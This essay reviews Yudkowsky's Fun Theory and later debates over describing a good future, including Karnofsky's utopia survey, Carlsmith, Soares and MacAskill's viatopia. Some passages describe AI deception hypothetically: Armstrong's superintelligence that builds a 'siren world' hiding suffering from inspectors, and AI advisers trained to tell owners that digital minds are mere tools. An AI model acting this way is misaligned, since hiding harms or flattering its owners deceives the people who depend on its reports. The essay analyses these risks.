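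### How long a life could keep improving

People soon get used to improvements, a tendency psychologists call the hedonic treadmill. Some early studies found that lottery winners were not much happier than anyone else after a few years, or even months. In *Continuous Improvement*, Yudkowsky hesitates to remove this tendency from human nature, because that seems close to removing boredom. He asks instead whether life could improve faster than people get used to it.

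If the value of a life grows as the cube of the size of the mind living it, and that value must rise by 2 percent a year, then the mind must grow by about 0.66 percent a year, or tenfold every 350 years. The observable universe has about 10^80 atoms, enough for eighty tenfold increases, so the mind runs out of atoms after about 28,000 years.

Yudkowsky's figure allows for a mind that starts from a single atom. A human brain already has roughly 10^26 atoms and our galaxy perhaps 10^68, so growing from one to the other would take forty-two tenfold steps, or about 15,000 years. This is why he says that minds needing exponentially more resources would live for only millennia, even with a whole galaxy to use. Having a million galaxies instead of one would add only six steps, or about 2,100 years.

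If a mind needs to grow by only a fixed amount each year, it could last until the end of the universe in many versions of cosmology. It could even have children, because a steadily growing population of steadily growing minds needs resources in proportion to the square of the time. Hanson had suggested another way around limited resources, saying he knew of "no law limiting economic value per atom". A digital mind might record its pleasure as a number and write down larger numbers, but Yudkowsky didn't know whether a larger number would feel better.

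Several commenters called all this premature. One compared it to building the hundredth floor of a house of cards without knowing what the fifth should look like. Another reader questioned the need for growth and would have been content with random ups and downs, as long as they were big enough to prevent boredom. This reader had a bad memory and didn't expect to need bigger and bigger swings. Yudkowsky's reasons for exponential growth are that people notice proportional differences and that larger brains form larger memories. Neither reason shows that a life must keep improving to be good, and if it doesn't have to, the short lifespan no longer follows.

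### Help that leaves people something to do

In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that makes sure you have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that you will earn $999,750 by yourself, so it gives you $250. You seem to have earned nearly all the money, but if you had done nothing, the AI would have given you the full million. An AI that gave you a million whatever you did would help you far more but interfere less, because every dollar you earned would add to your total.

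Yudkowsky's solution is a world with better rules that are the same for everyone and stable enough to understand. People know gravity won't adapt to them, so instead of praying to it to spare their aeroplanes, they learn how it works and use it. He had already suggested something like this to Hanson.

A commenter doubted that such rules could be simple, because rules that made life better in the ways people care about might have to be so complicated that they amounted to an alien mind running the world. Yudkowsky answered that judges also reason in complicated ways, and that people can predict judges because they reason like them. That helps with rules a human judge could apply, but it doesn't show that such rules would be enough to prevent the harms he wanted to avoid.

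A greater mind may also make people unimportant, even if it treats them well. In *Amputation of Destiny* Yudkowsky complains that the four children in C. S. Lewis's Narnia are "just along for the ride", because the lion Aslan musters the armies and could have led them alone. Iain Banks's Culture novels have the same problem, because superintelligences called Minds do everything important. Yudkowsky would either keep such beings well away from human affairs or change people's emotions so that being overshadowed doesn't bother them.

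One of Banks's characters already doesn't mind that machines could do his work. As a commenter recalled, he waits on tables and cleans up in a café because he likes serving people. Another reader noticed that nobody in the Culture wants to become a Mind. Letting people grow would suit Yudkowsky's view of intelligence better than changing their feelings, but it wouldn't help those who want to stay as they are and still matter.

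### Other people, and pain

Yudkowsky opposes replacing human lovers with artificial ones made to please. Other minds are among the most complicated things people deal with, and he thinks making relationships easier would make human life simpler in a bad way. In his short story "Failed Utopia #4-2", a superintelligence with slightly wrong goals sends men to Mars and women to Venus and gives each of them an ideal partner. He admits that the underlying problem is real, since the average man did not evolve to make the average woman happy, or vice versa. He would instead nudge both sexes until they could solve it themselves.

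Complexity is a weak reason, because a bitter divorce is complicated too. Yudkowsky's point that people want to love someone real is stronger, but it applies only to partners who have no conscious experience, and it offers little to someone who would otherwise be alone.

His post on pain, "Serious Stories", begins with the advice that stories are about people's pain. A story in which nothing goes wrong is painful to read, and he wondered whether living such a life would be painful too. At present, pain can be more intense than pleasure. An unskilled torturer can cause more pain in thirty seconds than an expert lover can give pleasure in thirty minutes. Yudkowsky would keep pain but make it proportionate. Touching a hot stove might still give you a blister, but glancing away for two seconds would not put you in a wheelchair for life.

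The alternative is to abolish pain. Yudkowsky leaned against this, though he wasn't sure his preference could last. Unlike Orwell, he thought pleasure would probably keep its meaning without pain for contrast, because the brain handles the two in different systems. If so, his case for keeping pain depends mostly on the comparison with stories, and he himself says we judge stories and lives by different standards.

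### The danger of an attractive picture

Yudkowsky ends *31 Laws of Fun* by warning that imagining a much better world may "suck out your soul like an emotional vacuum cleaner". He had felt this when imagining the world without textbooks, and he discussed it at more length in "Seduced by Imagination". He argued there that detailed pleasant scenarios make people forget how little they know about the future and make their actual lives seem poor by comparison. He thought that vague hopes, if justified, might also be more enjoyable than detailed ones.

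This does not contradict "Visualizing Eutopia". You can ask whether a future leaves people anything to do without daydreaming about living there. But the two pieces of advice are hard to follow together, because an ordinary day in a better world is the kind of detail that draws people into daydreaming. After inventing his world, Yudkowsky began to think that getting rid of textbooks might really be a good idea. He had no way to tell whether he had discovered something about his values or talked himself into the idea.

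In 2014 Stuart Armstrong, who worked on AI risk at Oxford, described an evil superintelligence that must show people possible futures and will honestly bring about whichever one they approve. It designs a "siren world", which looks irresistible but hides enormous suffering where no human inspector will find it. Armstrong thought he might fall for one that at first looked complicated, wrong and scary, and then gradually seemed to teach him what he had always valued. Yudkowsky's experience with the textbooks was very similar, so a frightening picture of the future can mislead people as easily as a reassuring one.

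Armstrong then argues that the problem doesn't require an evil designer. Siren worlds are among the possible futures, so anyone who searches all possible futures for the most appealing may pick one. Armstrong got the idea from a proposal by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that involved such a search. More often, the search would find a "marketing world", which hides nothing in particular but is picked because it seems good. It could beat a really good world, because people there wouldn't keep displaying their happiness for possible observers.

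He recommends searching less thoroughly. You could take the first acceptable world you find, or compare only the roughly 33 million worlds that twenty-five yes-or-no decisions produce, which are probably too few to include a marketing world by accident. A commenter objected that asking for less of what you measure doesn't get you more of what you don't measure, and that you have to aim for the other things too. Fun Theory helps by naming things that a simple measure of happiness would miss. It is safer as a checklist for a few proposals than as a target for a machine, which could satisfy every item and leave out whatever Yudkowsky forgot. He noticed himself that he had written nothing about humour.

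## What later writers on hopeful futures took up or rejected

Later writers returned to the question Yudkowsky had put to Hanson, but there is little sign that they got it from "Visualizing Eutopia". In June 2026 the post had 22 points from reader votes on LessWrong, compared with 74 for "Prolegomena to a Theory of Fun" and 138 for "Serious Stories". The gap in comments was smaller, with 37 on "Visualizing Eutopia" and 52 on "Prolegomena". LessWrong opened in 2009, so the votes come from later readers, while many of the comments date from the argument with Hanson. The post probably mattered more to people following that argument than to later readers.

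Writers who link to Fun Theory tend to choose *Building Weirdtopia*. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith linked to it in a 2021 essay on utopia, as did a 2025 ranking of possible endgames of AI development. Skoglund and elteerkers (2023), in *Existential Hope and Existential Risk*, also link to it and credit Yudkowsky with the word "weirdtopia", but they change its meaning. They write that he introduced it to explain that the future will seem weird to us because values drift over time. Yudkowsky required a weirdtopia to be arguably better, and drifting values could just as easily produce a world that is merely strange.

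Other writers share only an idea or a word with Yudkowsky. Holden Karnofsky's *Visualizing Utopia* (2021) has almost the same title, but Karnofsky credits Orwell with the complaint that utopias are dull and doesn't mention Yudkowsky. MacAskill (2025) uses "eutopia" throughout one essay in *Better Futures* and explains its Greek roots, also without mentioning Yudkowsky. The word is as old as Thomas More's *Utopia*. Yudkowsky's influence on Nate Soares is clearer. Soares led the institute Yudkowsky founded, quotes his account of what humanity would want on reflection, and writes about whether the stars will go towards "Fun" or paperclips.

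### Hope as the counterpart of risk

The term "existential hope" has a separate origin in Cotton-Barratt and Ord's *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015). They were trying to improve on Bostrom's definition of an existential risk as a threat of early extinction or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's potential. They imagined a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and leaves only a slight chance of escape. Calling its arrival an existential catastrophe would be wrong if people later escaped, because the damage wouldn't have been permanent, but not calling it one would leave out something we should try just as hard to prevent.

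Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. Suppose the future is worth 100 if people are free and nothing if the regime lasts, and that the chance of escape is one in a hundred. When the regime takes over, expected value falls from 100 to 1. If the last chance of escape then disappears, it falls to 0, which is a second catastrophe. If people do escape, it rises from 1 to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such a large rise an "existential eucatastrophe", after Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale, and they call the chance of one "existential hope". They think the origin of life was probably an existential eucatastrophe.

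The paper's footnotes cite Bostrom, Tolkien and Hanson, but not Yudkowsky. The Hanson work is his 1998 essay on the "great filter", the idea that at least one step between dead matter and a civilisation spreading through space must be very improbable.

"Value" in these definitions means whatever we care about, so the definitions fit any picture of a good future, or none. That makes it hard to agree on which events to hope for. The Foresight Institute, which runs a programme on existential hope, counts safe fusion energy and cryopreservation as possible eucatastrophes. According to Skoglund and elteerkers, Cotton-Barratt has a much stricter standard. He doubts that emulating human brains would qualify, or even having machines do all the work needed to keep everyone comfortable, because the effect on the long-term future is unclear. To settle the disagreement, people would have to compare the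 worlds these inventions lead to, and the definitions don't help with that. Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, also treats the eucatastrophe as the natural inverse of the catastrophe, and asks how useful the notion would be in practice.

Skoglund and elteerkers value hopeful visions mainly as a way to motivate people. They acknowledge a bias, because elteerkers runs Foresight's programme and Skoglund is her partner. They suggest that a clearer sense of how good the future could be would bring more people into work on the long term, including technologists who dislike talk of risk. They quote the futures researcher Anders Sandberg, who says you have to be optimistic about the future to want to save it. Such visions may be lacking. Rudolf and Florence, in *Positive visions for AI*, observe that Yudkowsky's early circle talked about colonising the universe, but that visions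 of what AI could achieve have shrunk as AI has come closer, partly because people who expect extinction concentrate on preventing it.

Yudkowsky instead wanted a picture of the future to test its author's understanding. The author still learns something from a picture that fails the test, whereas a recruiter would drop it and look for a more appealing one. Armstrong's search ends up with a marketing world because it picks futures for their appeal. Skoglund and elteerkers themselves list related dangers, including overconfidence and faster AI development without enough attention to safety.

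### What people say they would like

Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, tried to find out which utopias appeal to people. He looked for a field of social science on the subject and found only Utopian Studies, a branch of literary criticism. People he spoke to at its annual conference often said they had come because it was close by.

*Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* also reports a survey in which Karnofsky collected visions of utopia from existing writings, added some of his own, and had several hundred people rate the most promising on a five-point scale. No utopia averaged as high as 4. The highest-rated was a world of freedom, where people can buy and sell anything, choose how to spend their days, and do as they like unless they interfere with somebody else. This surprised him, because the respondents were overwhelmingly on the political left, and a utopia he had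 written around government did very badly. Single features scored much better than whole worlds. "No one goes hungry", an end to violent conflict, and an end to discrimination by race or gender each averaged at least 4.5.

These results are better evidence of which descriptions appeal to people than of which futures would be good. The description of the winning world also stated that everyone in it feels happy and fulfilled and has strong friendships, so respondents may have been rating that promise more than the freedom. All three of the popular features remove something bad, like the relief from toothache in Orwell's example, so the results show what people want to get rid of but give almost no evidence of what they would do afterwards.

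Karnofsky thinks detailed utopias fail because they sound dull, homogeneous and alien. They lack conflict, describe one way of life as if it suited everyone, and leave out familiar things that people value but can't list. His example is *Walden Two*, B. F. Skinner's novel about a planned community where people work four hours a day and spend the rest on art, sport and study. Each sentence in a summary of the novel sounds like an improvement to him, yet he pictures fake smiles and people playing tennis half-heartedly while wondering what it is all for. A writer can avoid these problems by describing only freedom and choice, but that gives readers nothing to picture.

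Karnofsky's solution is to describe a range of worlds and let readers find their own place in it. The worlds range from the most conservative, which is the present world without cancer, to the most radical, where everyone feels the greatest possible pleasure all the time. Between them he puts a world where nobody needs to work to live and many people make or enjoy very ambitious art. In one "song", the listener lives through fifty years of a fictional person's life, including a long marriage and a divorce, and then walks into a bar where a band is playing exactly the right music. People in this world still fail, envy each other and argue about taste. A fourth world, which Karnofsky finds slightly duller, is similar, but almost everyone has become calmer through meditation and suffers less when things go wrong.

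Karnofsky prefers a waiting room with a door to each of these utopias. People choose a door and how they will reconsider. They can remember that they are free to leave, or they can forget the waiting room and return to it after ten years. Yudkowsky left open the problem that a challenge feels less real when people know about a shortcut. Forgetting is a neat answer, because someone who has forgotten the exit can struggle in earnest and has agreed to it beforehand. But people who remember the waiting room must then be unable to convince the others that it exists. Somebody has to enforce this across every world, so Karnofsky's most liberal utopia needs something like the singleton that Yudkowsky wanted and Hanson feared.

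Letting everyone choose also requires enough of everything for everyone. A writer known as plex, who hopes for a universe full of different utopias under a protective singleton, suggested in an interview that there could be many Earth-like planets for people who want to live differently. The interviewer compared this to telling Native Americans that there was land just as good across the river. Plex calls this the Jerusalem problem, because several groups want the original Jerusalem no matter how many copies are built. Plex would work out what trades people would accept, so that those most attached to the old Earth could keep it in exchange for much of their share of the rest of the universe. This conflict, which letting everyone choose seems to avoid, appeared only when the two tried to say who would live where.

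Karnofsky expects people to improve the world through many small decisions, dropping the changes they dislike, and thinks the result would be far better than anything we can imagine now. He doesn't want anyone to design a utopia and then build it. His view is the best reason for not describing a good future in much detail, but it requires that people can still drop a change after they have tried it. Yudkowsky asked his question because he thought a superintelligence might take that ability away.

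### How strange the best future might be

Carlsmith objects that detailed utopias, which he calls "concrete" utopias, are too small. Many of them are today's world with the problems removed and a favourite style added. One friend of his, for example, hopes to sit on a giant pile of pizza and play video games all day. Carlsmith doesn't mind that such utopias are unappealing, and he thinks our failure to describe a perfect society is very weak evidence about whether one is possible.

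He illustrates the mistake with a 2015 remark by Bostrom, who imagined great apes considering whether to evolve into humans and listing plenty of bananas as an advantage. Yudkowsky had used almost the same comparison in 2008, though that doesn't show that Bostrom took it from him. Yudkowsky used the apes to explain why people are embarrassed to answer, but thought people should try anyway. Bostrom concluded that we are unlikely to work out a detailed blueprint, and he didn't want to declare, with a limited human brain, what is best for a civilisation a billion years from now.

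Carlsmith contrasts concrete utopias with "sublime" ones, which stress how far the best future lies beyond our understanding. Sublime utopias can easily become empty. "Eternal union with God", for example, is less parochial than a Heaven full of hymns, but it gives people less to want. To avoid this, he starts from the best moments people have had, such as times of love or beauty when life suddenly seemed more real, and imagines minds that could go much further in the same direction. He takes this method from Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia" and thinks such moments come close to proving that life can be far better than it usually is.

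Striking moments show what a human brain can feel for a short time. They are weaker evidence about an ordinary day, which is what Yudkowsky recommended picturing, because they may be striking partly due to their rarity. Carlsmith says the method also applies to relationships and communities, where the evidence lasts longer. He also admits that human values may be too limited for people to care about experiences much deeper than those they know.

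Carlsmith links to Fun Theory but rejects its project for now. He thinks a much wiser and safer species should work out utopia in detail. Our task is to protect the chance of someone doing so, which requires only a rough idea of how much is at stake.

Soares agrees that the best future would look alien to us. In his 2022 essay, written with help from his colleague Rob Bensinger, he says he wants human values to mature. He hopes for friends with silicon minds and for encounters with aliens who strain our idea of what is good, and he expects most of his own concrete ideas about the future to look quaint. These views answer the common suspicion that people who want to control a superintelligence's values want to preserve their own tastes forever. Soares predicts a worthless future by default because he expects the first superintelligences to have goals that lead to nothing interesting, even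 by very broad standards.

He also thinks never building superintelligence would be a disaster. He very roughly guesses that humanity would then have a 50 percent chance of eventual defeat by evolved aliens, a 30 percent chance of defeat by an AI that aliens had lost control of, and a 20 percent chance of keeping its part of the universe. He acknowledges that these figures depend on guesses about aliens nobody has observed. His other reason is that what the future should look like is a subtle question, and he expects people to answer it better with the help of a reliable superintelligence. He can imagine one that puts up some guardrails and hands many choices back to humans, which is close to what Yudkowsky had guessed in 2008.

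Soares calls an outcome a "strong utopia" if it realises at least 95 percent of the future's potential value, and he expects one if people fully solve the problem of aiming a superintelligence at what they would ideally want. A commenter complained that this was true by definition. Bensinger replied that most people should indeed agree with it, and that he had included the question to bring out differences in how they use the words. That is a fair answer, but it leaves open what people would ideally want, so someone who accepts Soares's whole argument still doesn't know what to aim a superintelligence at.

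### A world where everyone gets what they want

In the essay "No Easy Eutopia", MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider a future in which people stay in charge and things go well, a case that Yudkowsky's argument about steering largely missed. They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people at any one time, who are free to do almost anything that harms nobody, without war, environmental destruction or much animal suffering. They argue that even this world could lose most of the value it might have had.

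They suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, not their sum. Suppose six factors, each scored from 0 to 1, have scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, but the product is only 0.021, so the future has about 2 percent of the value it could have had. Raising the lowest score to 0.9 would increase the average only to 0.93, but it would make the product about thirty times larger, or 0.64. Many moderate flaws have a similar effect. With five independent factors, each equally likely to take any score from 0 to 1, the expected average is 0.5, but the expected product is 0.5 to the fifth power, or about 0.03.

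The factors include how people treat digital minds, how they share out the resources of space, and what they take a good life to be. The last is awkward for Fun Theory. If a good life needs autonomy, knowledge and real friendship, a universe of blissful "happiness machines" wastes almost everything. But if only pleasant experience matters, a universe full of striving and discovery is the wasteful one, because the same resources could have supported far more bliss. People who followed Yudkowsky's laws would do well in the first case but very badly in the second, and they might never notice their mistake.

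The multiplication is a toy model, as MacAskill and Moorhouse say, and its results depend heavily on the factors being independent. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably get other things right too, which would make high products more common than if the factors were independent. Some flaws may also subtract from a good world's value without reducing the value of everything else in it.

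A more basic objection comes from how MacAskill and Moorhouse measure value. They set extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. If a fifty-fifty gamble between those two would be better than getting some other future for certain, that other future is worth less than half the best one. So if the common-sense utopia falls below half, we should hope for the gamble. Many people would be horrified by this, and by the essay's own definition their horror is a reason to rate the common-sense utopia above half. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that their view isn't intuitively obvious, and add that hoping for a gamble is different from having the right to take it. They reply that it is hard to construct a plausible moral view on which eutopia is easy to reach. For example, if value grows in proportion to resources, a future that uses only our solar system misses nearly all the possible value,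 however happy its people are.

If they are right, improving the futures in which humanity survives matters a lot. MacAskill illustrates this with an 80 percent chance of survival and a surviving future worth 10 percent of the best one. Making survival certain would add 2 percent of the best future's value (20 percent of 10 percent). Making the surviving future as good as possible would add 72 percent (80 percent of the missing 90 percent), or thirty-six times as much. He is less sure that anyone knows how to improve the surviving future, and regards this as the strongest argument against his approach.

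### Leaving the answer for later

MacAskill thinks the target is very small, but he also says we should assume that we have almost no idea what the best futures would look like, and that committing to one vision now would be a great mistake. He proposes aiming for "viatopia", a state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. In a later essay he compares this approach to that of lost travellers who climb to higher ground to see where they are. A viatopia would probably have material abundance, little risk of catastrophe, many options still open, and debates in which better arguments tend to win.

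A commenter on that essay asked when viatopia would recommend anything different from "protopianism", the policy of fixing the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill's own example is whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to gain wisdom and security first. Someone who only fixes urgent problems might speed it up. But deciding how long a delay is worthwhile requires at least a rough idea of how much better the eventual future would be, so viatopia doesn't remove the need to picture that future.

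The same commenter suggested that well-regulated markets might be enough to steer society. Another reader objected that economists' theorems about ideal markets guarantee only an outcome where nobody can gain without somebody else losing, which is compatible with billions of people living in poverty. Seeing that as a failure requires judging the outcome as well as the procedure. MacAskill says a good deal about outcomes. His list of ways a pleasant future could go wrong answers Yudkowsky's question by describing what a good future must avoid, so he escapes most of the charge of evading it.

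croissanthology considers handing the whole discussion to AI and at first calls the idea "cowardly". If people value courage and want to keep it, the essay asks, why would they give their hardest problem to another intelligence because it is too hard? It then takes the other side and imagines descendants who find it absurd that anyone hesitated, since the method worked and saved the world.

Yudkowsky objected to leaving the question to a machine mainly because he doubted that people who had never tried to answer it could get a good answer from one, not because he thought they lacked courage. Calling the method a success assumes that somebody can recognise a good answer. Soares takes this problem more seriously in his version of the plan. He would use early AI only to stop others from building dangerous systems, and then give humanity as long as it needs before aiming a superintelligence at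 anything so open-ended.

People could also have AI argue with them about utopia but make the decision themselves, so that they could reject its arguments and learn from the attempt. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out a risk in relying on such advisers. Owners of digital minds would have an interest in hearing that those minds are mere tools, and might, without quite admitting it to themselves, train their AI advisers to say so.
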